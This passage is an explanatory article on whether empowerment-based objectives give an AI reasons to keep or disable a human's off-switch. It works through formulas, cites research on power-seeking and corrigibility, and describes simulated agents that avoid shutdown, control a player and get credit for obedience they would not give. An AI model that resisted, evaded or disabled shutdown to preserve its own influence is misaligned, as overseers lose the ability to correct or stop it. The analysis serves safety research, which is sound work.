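# Whether a human-empowerment term protects the human's power to switch off an AI

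## Empowerment, the off-switch and the objective that joins them

Empowerment, in artificial intelligence research, is a measure of how much an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) can influence what it will later perceive. Since 2005 researchers have used it as a general-purpose objective for robots and video-game characters, which pick actions that lead to states of high empowerment. The objective can include the machine's own empowerment, that of a person nearby, or both. A machine whose objective includes the person's empowerment has an incentive to leave that person with many options, which may include switching the machine off.

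Suppose a household robot cooks, carries laundry and steadies its elderly owner on the stairs. It has an off-switch, which here means any way for a human to stop the robot. The switch works only if the robot leaves it enabled and pressing it stops the robot. Many objectives would give the robot a reason to tamper with it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the designers instead reward empowerment, partly the robot's own and partly the owner's. Shutdown reduces the robot's own empowerment to zero, so any weight on it gives the robot a reason to resist. The owner's control of the switch is also a form of power, so weight on the owner's empowerment gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working. But the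 owner also depends on the robot to get upstairs, and loses that help when the robot is off. The question is how strong each of these incentives is, and when the owner's share of the objective keeps the switch working.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for one quantity behind several things that living creatures seek. Sugar around a bacterium, social rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account have little in common physically, but each gives its holder more options. Klyubin and colleagues measured these options using channel capacity, a quantity from information theory, with the agent's actions as the channel's input and its later sensor readings as the output. Simply counting the available actions would be crude, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have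 different results on different occasions.

Two steps lead to the definition. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the output $Y$ reveals on average about the input $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid x')}$$

Its value depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best possible mix of inputs. Empowerment over $n$ steps is then the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, to the sensor state $S$ at the end of the sequence:

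$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

Suppose the robot has eight actions, each of which puts a cup on a different shelf, and a camera that sees where the cup ends up. The best mix uses every action equally often. Each result then has probability 1 given its action and 1/8 overall, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 8 and the robot's empowerment is 3 bits. If the gripper is broken and all eight actions leave the cup on the table, the ratio is 1 and the empowerment is 0. Noise gives values in between. If the arm misses half the time and puts the cup one shelf too far to the right (wrapping from the last shelf to the first), the robot can still use every second action, because no two of those can put the cup on the same shelf. That leaves four reliable choices, or 2 bits.

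Without noise, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable sensor states (*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, 2018). A robot on an open grid that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions has 25 two-step sequences, but they end in only 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is about 3.7 bits. In a corridor one cell wide, it can reach only five cells and its empowerment falls to 2.3 bits, so a robot driven by its own empowerment tends to avoid corridors.

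The one large choice the formula leaves to the designer is what counts as the sensor. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand rather than the right makes no difference to someone who senses only the visible page, but it does to someone who also feels their hands. Empowerment therefore includes only control whose effects the agent can perceive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses channel capacity, with an explicit matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the model of the household robot owner's senses leaves out whether the robot is running, the owner's ability to stop it adds to the owner's empowerment only through its effects on things the model does include.

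Most empowerment calculations also fix the whole action sequence in advance and use sensor readings only at the end. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) adopts these "open loop" sequences because they make the mathematics far simpler. However, the calculation then leaves out reactions, and people mostly use an off-switch in reaction to something they have just seen.

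### The appeal of an objective without a goal

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open their survey, *Empowerment*, by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open and without imagining their lives with and without it, because they prefer to be prepared. Empowerment expresses that preference as a number. An agent can compute it from local knowledge of what its actions do, without a specified task, and the units are the same for any body and any surroundings.

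An empowerment objective is attractive because people don't have to tell the machine what they want. Human goals are hard to state, they change, and observed behaviour often fits several of them equally well. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) models a robot that cannot access the human's reward and maximises a form of the human's empowerment instead. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant built on a language model. When a programmer's next lines are easy to predict, typing them is a chore that involves little choice. The method therefore trains the assistant to write the longest continuation that a language model rates as sufficiently likely, and to stop where the text becomes hard to predict and the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people,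 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study is small, and predictability is only a stand-in for the programmer's empowerment, but the result shows that this approach can make an assistant more useful without a model of anyone's intentions.

A drawback of empowerment is that it ignores goals. It counts any option that makes a difference the agent can perceive, however little the option matters to the agent. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that it can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the creature's eyes, whether or not seeing the flash does the creature any good.

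### Three channels between a person and a robot

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) is the fullest proposal for using empowerment around people. Under Isaac Asimov's three laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, must obey humans, and must protect its own existence, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Robots have no firm grasp of a word like "harm", and lawyers argue over it too. Salge and Polani wanted something a robot could calculate, so they loosely matched each law to a channel capacity.

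Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect its own sensors, and serves as a proxy for self-preservation. A robot that can no longer act has zero empowerment, so a breakdown needs no separate penalty. Salge and colleagues had already written in 2013 that, from this perspective, vanishing empowerment is equivalent to death.

Human empowerment measures how much the human's actions can affect what the human's sensors register, but the robot, not the human, acts to increase it. This is the counterpart of the law against harm. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does so, and low when the robot stands close enough to get in the person's way. When the person is nowhere near the beam, blocking it does not raise their empowerment. To compute human empowerment,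 the robot must recognise the human, know what the human can do and model what the human perceives. Salge and Polani acknowledge that none of these is trivial.

The third quantity is transfer empowerment, the influence of one agent's actions on what another agent perceives. Salge and Polani measure it from the human's actions to the robot's sensors and treat it as a rough basis for obedience. The influence can pass directly through the world, as when a person pushes the robot, or through the robot's own responses. A robot that always responds to a gesture in the same way raises its owner's transfer empowerment, and the owner can learn to use the gesture as a command. In another of their simulations, the robot has a simple off-switch that halts it whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. The map shows a ring of slightly raised transfer empowerment around that distance, because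 there the person can step forward to stop the robot or step back to let it move.

Salge and Polani offer these as proofs of principle in small simulated worlds and do not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour. They considered ranking the three quantities strictly, as Asimov ranked his laws, with the human's empowerment first. But the robot can nearly always find some tiny further gain in the first quantity, so the other two would never affect its choices. A weighted sum avoids this, but any particular weights look arbitrary. As a possible solution, they conjecture that human empowerment alone might produce the other two behaviours if the time horizon is long enough, since a robot has to stay in working order to protect anyone later.

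### The weighted sum

A year earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), had put such a sum to work in a game. Their agent is a non-player character, or NPC: a figure under the computer's control, here a companion who follows the player through a dungeon full of enemies. At each turn the companion takes the action with the highest value of

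$$\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{C}]+\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P}]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T}]$$

where the three terms are the companion's own empowerment, the player's, and transfer empowerment. The $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value: the companion cannot know what the player will do next, so it averages over the possibilities. Guckelsberger and colleagues set the weights at 0.2 for the companion, 0.5 for the player and 0.3 for transfer. They found these numbers by trial, with the aim of putting the player first, and used a lookahead of two turns by default.

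Transfer empowerment runs the opposite way in this paper, from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, and is meant to keep the companion close enough to be useful. Salge and Polani later gave two reasons for preferring the human-to-robot direction. First, a robot can adjust how it responds to a person, but the person shouldn't be expected to adjust to raise the robot's score. Second, when a person and a robot both influence the same quantity, one can gain control at the other's expense. Near the shutdown distance, for example, the person gains influence over the robot's position where the robot loses it. Rewarding the robot for its influence on the human could therefore encourage it to take control away from the person.

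The signs of the weights matter as much as their sizes. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) kept the formula, again with transfer running from the NPC to the player, but turned the companion into an enemy by giving the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5.

Without the transfer term, the objective for the household robot is

$$J=w_r\,\mathfrak{E}_r+w_h\,\mathfrak{E}_h$$

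The first part, with weight $w_r$ on the robot's own empowerment, is the self-term, and the second, with weight $w_h$ on the owner's, is the human term. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a small kitchen with 3 bits of empowerment, while its owner is stuck in the corner with 1. If the robot backed into the hall, its empowerment would drop to 2 bits and the owner's would rise to 3. With the companion's weights, $w_r = 0.2$ and $w_h = 0.5$, staying scores 1.1 and moving scores 1.9, so the robot moves. With the weights swapped, staying scores 1.7 and moving scores 1.6, so the robot stays and the owner remains stuck.

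### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The human term can use a measure other than channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a key part of power. Their alternative, goal-based power, starts from a list of goals that a person might conceivably have. Each goal is defined as the set of world states in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which supper is on the table. The AI does not try to infer which goal the person actually has.

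For each goal $g$, Heitzig and Potham define the attainment capability $C$ of a human $h$ in state $s$:

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_h^{g}(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. The expected value rests on a model of how this person would behave in pursuit of that goal, how other people behave, and what the AI itself will do. $C$ is thus a discounted probability of success. Individual power, in bits, adds these up over all the goals:

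$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

If we ignore the delay, an owner who can have any one of eight dishes for certain has 3 bits of power, the same as for the eight shelves. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and penalises unreliable options. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta=2$, partly for symmetry. With $k$ outcomes as the goals, complete control gives $+\log_2 k$ bits, and when chance alone picks the outcome with equal odds, $\zeta=2$ gives exactly $-\log_2 k$.

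The two measures give different values when outcomes are uncertain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose the first coin yields soup or salad, and the second yields fish or rice. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both situations, because the outcome always reveals which choice the person made. Goal-based power with $\zeta=2$ is 1 bit for the two certain outcomes but $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ for the coins, because the person can get each of the four dishes only half the time.

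The two measures also treat human error differently. Channel capacity assumes an agent who can use every option perfectly, so adding options never lowers it. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to pick the better option but sometimes errs, with a parameter $\beta_h$ for how reliably they choose. At $\beta_h=2$ and $\zeta=2$, their formula gives the most power, about 1.1 bits, when the person has six options. With twenty options, power falls to 0.65 bits because the person so often picks the wrong one, while channel capacity rises from 2.6 bits to 4.3. For a perfectly rational person making a single decision, with $\zeta=1$, the two measures are closely related, and goal-based power is never smaller than channel capacity.

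Heitzig and Potham then combine power across people and over time into one long-term objective. This objective includes only human power, so $w_r$ is zero in the notation above, and their AI acts to keep itself running only as a means of increasing the human term.

### Pausing, destroying, and having a switch without pressing it

"Turning the robot off" can mean pressing a pause button or a destroy button. The human can reverse a pause, for example by stopping the robot on Monday evening and starting it again on Tuesday, but destruction is permanent. Heitzig and Potham include both in a small model of their objective, in which a human can toggle a paused robot back into action but no transition leads out of the destroyed state. A pause leaves the owner without help on the stairs temporarily, and destruction does so permanently. A short lookahead can hide this difference, because if a pause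 lasts longer than the $n$ steps in the empowerment formula, the robot's own empowerment is zero whether it is paused or destroyed.

Either event can also come at a bad moment. Salge and Polani call the kill switch, which stops all of a robot's motors at once, "drastic and crude". They point out that an immediate stop can injure someone when the robot is in the middle of a vital task. For example, a robot could freeze while holding its owner halfway up the stairs.

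Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it, so having an off-switch is different from pressing it. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the top of a cliff. The agent may prefer to stand where it could jump, because jumping is one more option, yet never jump, because it would break at the bottom or face a long climb back. In the same way, a working off-switch can add to the owner's empowerment even when nobody presses it. Pressing it turns the robot off and leaves the owner with whatever options remain, including restarting the robot if the button only paused it. An AI that compares leaving the switch enabled with disabling it therefore needs an estimate of how often the human will press it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, that estimate consists of two probabilities per time step, $p$ for a pause and $q$ for destruction.

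## Why a weight on the AI's own empowerment works against shutdown

An AI that is off has zero empowerment by definition, without any special rule about shutdown. Once the household robot is off, all eight of its shelf-placing actions lead to the same result, because the cup stays where it was, just as it did when the gripper was broken. Its empowerment is also zero for action sequences of any length. A robot whose camera kept recording after its motors stopped would have zero empowerment too, because the images would change as the owner walked about but would not depend on the robot's actions.

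In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent acted in a simulated world of earth blocks with a stream of deadly lava. Its only goal was high empowerment, and it usually left the blocks that held back the lava in place. To cross the stream, it took a block from a safe distance and used it as a bridge. A human with an off-switch threatens the agent's empowerment in the same way as the lava. In the weighted sum $J$, a robot with 3 bits of empowerment and a self-weight of 0.2 gets 0.6 from the self-term at each step while it runs, and nothing while it is off.

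### When shutdown is only possible

Usually the robot faces a chance of shutdown, and information theory has a standard model for this. An erasure channel either delivers a message intact or delivers a blank. Suppose that, with probability $s$, someone switches the robot off before it can act, whichever action it was about to take. With probability $1-s$ the camera image reveals the action as before. With probability $s$ the result is the same "off" state for all eight actions and reveals nothing. The average information is therefore $1-s$ times what it was, for any mix of actions, and so is the maximum:

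$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{risk}}=(1-s)\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{on}}$$

With 3 bits and $s=0.2$, the robot's empowerment is 2.4 bits. The formula assumes that the off state looks different from every ordinary result. If the off state looked the same as a cup on the first shelf, the empowerment would be even lower.

A shutdown risk that the robot cannot change lowers the score of every option equally, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another. The robot begins to resist when some action leads to a state with a smaller $s$. If the owner can reach the switch in the kitchen but not in the cellar, and the rooms are otherwise alike, the self-term is higher in the cellar by $0.6\,w_r$.

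Guckelsberger and colleagues built something close to an erasure channel into their dungeon game. In many games, a wounded character can act as well as a healthy one until it loses its last health point, so a short lookahead detects no loss of empowerment until death is near. In their game, each action failed with a probability equal to the share of health the character had lost, and a failed action had the same effect as idling. Empowerment therefore fell gradually with each wound. Unlike an erasure, which is always recognisable, a failed action looks the same as a deliberate choice to idle.

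### The cost over a longer horizon

The loss in a single step is small, but permanent shutdown removes every later step too. Suppose the objective adds up the self-term over time with discount factor $\gamma$, and the AI would otherwise have $e$ bits of empowerment per step. Permanent shutdown from the next step onwards costs

$$w_r\,e\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)=\frac{w_r\,e\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

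For $e=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the cost is $297\,w_r$, or 59.4 at a self-weight of 0.2. It is only $27\,w_r$ at $\gamma=0.9$ but $2{,}997\,w_r$ at $\gamma=0.999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The kind of shutdown matters as well, as these values for $e=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$ show:

| Event | Cost to the self-term |
|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown from the next step | $297\,w_r$ |
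| A 1% chance of permanent shutdown at every step | $149\,w_r$ |
| Permanent shutdown after 100 more steps | $109\,w_r$ |
| A ten-step pause from the next step | $28\,w_r$ |

The amount in the second row is also how much the self-term would rise if the AI disabled a destroy button that the human presses with a probability of 1% per step. So even a rarely used switch can give the AI a large incentive to disable it. The pause lowers the self-term much less because the AI regains its 3 bits on the eleventh step.

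The published agents face much less pressure than these sums suggest, because they don't add up future empowerment. They take whichever action leads to the next state with the highest $n$-step empowerment, so a shutdown beyond those $n$ steps doesn't affect their choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) used this rule to make a simulated pendulum swing up and balance, with roughly the shortest lookahead that worked. The agent in the lava world calculated 15-step empowerment but compared only states one step away. Longer horizons take a lot of computation, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* notes. With five actions, there are about 30 billion fifteen-step sequences. If the owner needs twenty steps to reach the switch, a robot with a lookahead of fifteen has no reason to react until the owner is closer.

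An AI also doesn't react to a switch that is missing from its model. The robot calculates its empowerment from a forward model, which predicts the results of its actions. If that model contains no off state, $s$ is zero in the calculation, however often the owner intends to press the button. This protection can easily fail if the robot learns its model from experience, since a few pauses may be enough to teach it about the switch.

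### What simulated agents with a self-term did

Salge and Polani's simulation of a robot that halts near a person is the clearest case with an actual shutdown mechanism. They mapped the robot's own empowerment across the room and found that it was zero inside the shutdown circle and reduced for some distance outside it, because the person might step closer. A robot that sought higher empowerment would therefore keep away from people. To predict the person's movements, Salge and Polani sampled 2,000 random paths over the next three steps. When they instead assumed that the person was heading for the upper left, the low-empowerment zone shifted in that direction and its edge became sharper, so the robot could stay fairly close behind the person with little loss of empowerment. This robot can only move, so the simulation shows that it would avoid an off-switch but doesn't test whether it would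 disable one.

The dungeon companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues also avoided the person it was meant to help. The player had a weapon that could kill it, and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including a shot at the companion. It therefore tended to stay out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues considered this unnatural in an ally, so they left the self-term unchanged and added a "trust" rule, which deletes from the companion's predictions any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero.

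In another scene, two enemies attacked at once, one aiming at the companion and the other at the player. When the player would only be wounded, the companion saved itself first, let the player take the hit, and then killed the player's attacker. When the player had one health point left and would have died, the companion sacrificed itself. A weight of 0.2 on its own empowerment, against 0.5 on the player's, was enough to make the companion let the player be injured to save itself, but not enough to make it let the player die.

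In the 2018 version with an enemy character, Guckelsberger and colleagues used weights of 0.5 for the enemy's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, with a lookahead of three. The enemy dodged attacks and, when it could fly, escaped over lava. When its health was low, it pushed the player off the only tile that restored health. When they cut the weight on its own empowerment to 0.1 and changed the player's to −1, the enemy became a "daredevil" that chased the player at the risk of its own life. Because both weights changed, the lower weight on its own empowerment may not fully explain the new behavior.

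One result does isolate the effect of the self-weight. When the enemy could heal the player, it pushed the player into the lava and then healed them just enough to prevent death, because control over a living player added to its own empowerment. With a lower self-weight, it let the player die. A self-term can thus reward an AI for controlling a person as well as for surviving. All of this evidence comes from qualitative descriptions of behaviour in small, hand-built levels.

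### Staying on as a means to something else

An AI can have a reason to resist shutdown without any self-term, as the coffee-fetching machine does. Omohundro likewise argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a robot built only to win chess games would try to stop anyone from unplugging it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

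*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into theorems about agents that act optimally in a finite world. It defines power as the best result an agent can get, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state averages 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3.

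A related theorem concerns how many reward functions make each action best. Suppose an agent can end up in the off state or in either of two other states. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and the off state gets the highest reward in only two of them. In Pac-Man, "game over" is one of thousands of possible end states, so staying alive is best for most reward functions. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with $\gamma=0$ compares only the rewards of the next states, and the off state is as likely to be the best of these as any other. Turner and colleagues add that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

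Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The same theorem now implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so engineers could remove the danger by telling the AI about Dreamland. If a sophisticated AI would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to its attitude to shutdown too. Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own reward function, not rearranged versions of it, so it shuts itself down if being off is worth 3 and nothing else is worth more than 2.

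*The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question. It cites Krakovna and Kramar's extension of the theorems from optimal policies to goals that an AI learns in training, but it also reports Turner's own argument that trained policies do not optimise their reward.

These objections have less force against a self-term. The designers have already chosen the reward function, so nobody has to count possible ones, and its value in the off state is zero. The agents in the simulations calculate empowerment explicitly and take the highest-scoring action, so Turner's caution applies only to systems that learn from empowerment as a training reward. Dreamland, however, would attract an AI with a self-term. If the AI could reach any of 1,024 states there in one step and tell them apart, it would have 10 bits of empowerment,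 so it would leave a kitchen that offers 3 bits.

The self-term also differs from an ordinary goal in that neither success nor a replacement removes the AI's reason to stay on. A coffee-fetching machine has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived, and the chess robot could accept being unplugged if a stronger robot took over its games. The self-term, however, rewards the AI at every step for as long as it runs, and only for its own influence. Turner and colleagues also describe a small environment in which the move towards greater power is optimal only a third of the time because it is a detour for most goals, but the self-term makes power itself the goal.

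### Reasons to include a self-term anyway

Designers put a weight on the AI's own empowerment mainly to make the AI robust. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) credits empowerment with robust, self-preserving behaviour in robots and simulations. Guckelsberger and colleagues list "companion integrity" among a game companion's duties so that it can support the player in the long term. In CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content including non-player character behaviour*, a summary of the EU project behind this work, Salge describes the companion's first motivation as "It wants to stay alive".

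Salge and Polani support the idea with a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on Earth to be destroyed. Asimov's laws, read strictly, forbid the scratch. Salge and Polani suggest that the scratch may be better, because people would otherwise lose all the robots that protect them and carry out their commands. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead would miss those later losses, but a weight on its own empowerment gives it a reason to stay in working order now.

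But these are all benefits to people, so a human term with a long enough horizon should already reward them. Salge and Polani conjecture this, and Guckelsberger and colleagues expect the companion's self-preservation to emerge from its support for the player. Neither paper tests this with the self-weight at zero. If they are right, a self-term is most useful when the horizon is short. With a longer horizon, the human term rewards the same benefits, while the self-term's penalty for shutdown rises towards the hundreds calculated above.

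The two motives also conflict when the AI stops being useful. If the household robot develops a fault and starts blocking the stairs, the human term gives it a reason to accept shutdown, while the self-term still counts all the influence it would lose as a reason to resist. Even without a self-term, a robot may resist shutdown when its owner relies on it, because switching it off would take away some of the owner's power too.

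## How much an off-switch adds to the human's measured power

The owner also gains some power from a working off-switch. This gain, the switch value $b$, is the owner's measured power with a working switch minus their measured power without one. It helps determine whether the human term can outweigh the reasons to disable the switch. The same switch can add a full bit or almost nothing, depending on how the designer counts outcomes.

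### An extra outcome or twice as many

An owner who can have any one of eight dishes has 3 bits of power. Suppose the designer lists "robot off" as a ninth outcome beside the dishes. The owner now has $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits, so the switch adds 0.17. If the owner already has $k$ outcomes, the switch adds

$$b=\log_2(k+1)-\log_2 k=\log_2\frac{k+1}{k}$$

This is 0.014 bits for $k=100$ and 0.0014 for $k=1{,}000$. One more option hardly counts for a person who already has many.

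Now suppose that the owner can choose "on" or "off" with every dish, so that soup with the robot running and soup with the robot off are separate outcomes. The eight outcomes become sixteen, and the switch adds $\log_2 2k-\log_2 k=1$ bit, whatever $k$ is.

Many real switches fall between these two cases, because some outcomes are available only while the AI is running. If the owner has $k$ outcomes with the robot on and $m$ with it off, a working switch gives access to all $k+m$:

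$$b=\log_2\frac{k+m}{k}=\log_2\left(1+2^{-d}\right)$$

Here $d=\log_2 k-\log_2 m$ is the loss from the AI's absence. For an owner with 100 outcomes while the robot is on, the values are:

| Outcomes with the robot off | Loss from its absence ($d$) | Switch value ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 50 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits |

Therefore, the more the human depends on the robot, the more they lose by pressing the switch and the less the switch adds to their measured power. If the robot mostly gets in the way, so that $m$ is larger than $k$, the switch adds more than 1 bit.

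An AI that runs all the lifts in a building is close to the bottom row, because switching it off stops every lift. A robot vacuum cleaner is close to the top row, because its owner can do nearly everything else with or without it. If a household robot cooks soup and is then switched off, the soup stays on the table, so even an owner who can't cook can have both soup and a switched-off robot. The owner can't have both help on the stairs and a switched-off robot, because the robot has to be running while it helps. An owner who presses a destroy button keeps whatever the robot has already finished but loses everything that would still need it, including tomorrow's soup. A pause button comes closer to the full bit over a long horizon, because the owner can restart the robot in time for tomorrow.

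Heitzig and Potham count each button as a full bit of power. In their proof, a person has $y$ bits when the robot is running with both buttons disabled, $y+1$ with the pause button enabled, and $y+2$ with the destroy button enabled as well. While the robot is paused, the figures are $x+1$ and $x+2$, and after its destruction only $x$ remains. This fits their requirement that power in two independent situations must add up. But the buttons aren't independent of the rest of the person's life, since pressing one lowers the baseline from $y$ to $x$. A full bit therefore overstates a button's contribution when some outcomes need the robot to be running. Two bits for two buttons is also doubtful. Heitzig and Potham list four goals, which combine paused or not with destroyed or not, but their model has only one destroyed state. The buttons therefore lead to three distinct results (running, paused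 and destroyed), which are worth $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits.

Counting "off" as one extra outcome has a further weakness, because the result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into outcomes. If the list distinguishes ten ways of serving each of the eight dishes, $k$ rises to 80 and $b$ falls from 0.17 to 0.018, although nothing about the switch has changed. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list of goals can be distorted in this way, since some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest instead making every possible state of the world a separate goal, so that "off" counts once for each set of circumstances that can accompany it.

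### What the calculation must include

All these figures assume that the calculation takes the switch into account. When empowerment is measured as channel capacity, the human must be able to perceive the switch's effect. Salge and colleagues tested how much the choice of sensors affects empowerment by simulating an agent on a grid with a box. The places with high empowerment changed when the agent could sense the box's position as well as its own.

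In Salge and Polani's simulation of a robot that halts near a person, the person sensed only their own position and the robot sensed only its own. The person's ability to stop the robot therefore added nothing in itself to human empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that the choice of human sensors strongly affects which of a person's abilities the robot will protect.

Goal-based power doesn't depend on perception, because each goal is a set of world states. But an off-switch adds power of its own only if some goals distinguish "on" from "off". For example, it adds none if "soup on the table" counts as achieved whether the robot is on or off, and every other goal is equally broad.

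The switch's effect must also come soon enough to be counted. If the owner needs twenty steps to reach the switch, a fifteen-step calculation leaves it out of the owner's empowerment, just as it leaves the threat of shutdown out of the robot's. Goal-based power shrinks gradually with delay instead of cutting off at a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step for the owner, a twenty-step delay multiplies the attainment capability by 0.82. With $\zeta=2$, a switch that would otherwise add a full bit then adds 0.74 bits.

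Channel capacity counts an off-switch that the owner has never heard of, because it includes everything the owner's actions could bring about. Goal-based power leaves out a switch that the owner would never think of pressing. Heitzig and Potham designed the 2025 version of their measure to give the AI a reason to label its buttons properly.

### A switch that the AI would ignore

An off-button adds nothing to its owner's empowerment if the AI receives the signal and carries on, because pressing the button then has the same result as leaving it alone. This is true even if the button is intact, visible and within reach.

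Goal-based power gives the same answer, because it uses the AI's actual policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions. A goal that the person cannot attain under that policy contributes zero to the sum. Suppose every outcome would combine with "off" if the AI obeyed, but the AI obeys a press only with probability $c$. Ignoring delay, the switch value is then

$$b=\log_2\left(1+c^{\zeta}\right)$$

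With $\zeta=2$, an off-switch adds 1 bit to the owner's measured power if the AI always obeys it. The switch adds 0.86 bits at $c=0.9$, 0.32 bits at $c=0.5$, and nothing at $c=0$, so an AI with this objective gets no credit for a switch it would ignore.

The definition seems circular because the AI's policy and human power depend on each other. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by assuming a finite world in which no state recurs. They can then calculate backwards from the final states, so that the AI's later behaviour is already known at each step.

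Other calculations can miss the AI's refusal entirely. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the usual open-loop method cannot represent one agent reacting to another partway through a sequence of actions. Suppose the robot's forward model contains the rule "a press stops the robot" but leaves out the robot's own decisions. The owner then appears to have the full bit, even if the robot would cover the button whenever the owner reached for it. The robot would get a high score just for keeping the button intact.

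Timing is still a problem for a calculation that includes the AI's response. The switch adds to the owner's power before it is pressed, but the AI decides whether to obey afterwards. Suppose the destroy button only sends the robot a request, and the owner's future power will be $x$ bits if the robot obeys and $y$ bits if it refuses. A robot that maximises that power will refuse if $y$ is larger, and a calculation that accounts for this gives the switch a value of zero from the start. If the switch instead cuts the robot's electricity directly, the robot can't refuse after the press. It can only choose beforehand whether to disable the switch, and the owner has the extra power as long as the switch stays enabled.

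A binding promise could give a request the same force. Heitzig and Potham prove that their AI would commit in advance if it could, because a person who knows how the AI will react can plan better. But in the proof, the AI commits to the policy it would follow anyway, so the result doesn't show that it would promise to obey a press of the off-switch it would otherwise refuse.

### Rewarding influence over the AI

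Transfer empowerment, which measures how much the human's actions affect the robot's sensors, seems to reward a working switch more directly. If the robot stops when the human presses a button and otherwise carries on, the human has up to 1 bit of influence over its sensor readings. In Salge and Polani's shutdown simulation, transfer empowerment captured the human's ability to stop the robot, but human empowerment did not. Salge and Polani add that the two measures would be identical if the human and the robot could both sense everything. Human empowerment alone would then include the switch.

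However, transfer empowerment rewards every other kind of influence just as much. In another simulation, Salge and Polani's robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was comparatively high wherever the robot had a clear view, and it peaked at a distance from the person, outside the shutdown circle. A robot that reliably follows eight other commands gives its owner 3 bits, so ignoring a ninth command to stop would lower its score only slightly. Salge and Polani also note that only the consistency of the robot's response matters, so a robot that sped up at every press of the stop button could score as well as one that stopped.

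*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) proposes a measure that is closer to what an off-switch is for. Corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down without interfering. The proposal takes the channel capacity between the human's policy at time $t$ and the AI's policy at a later time $n$, given the current state and the AI's current policy:

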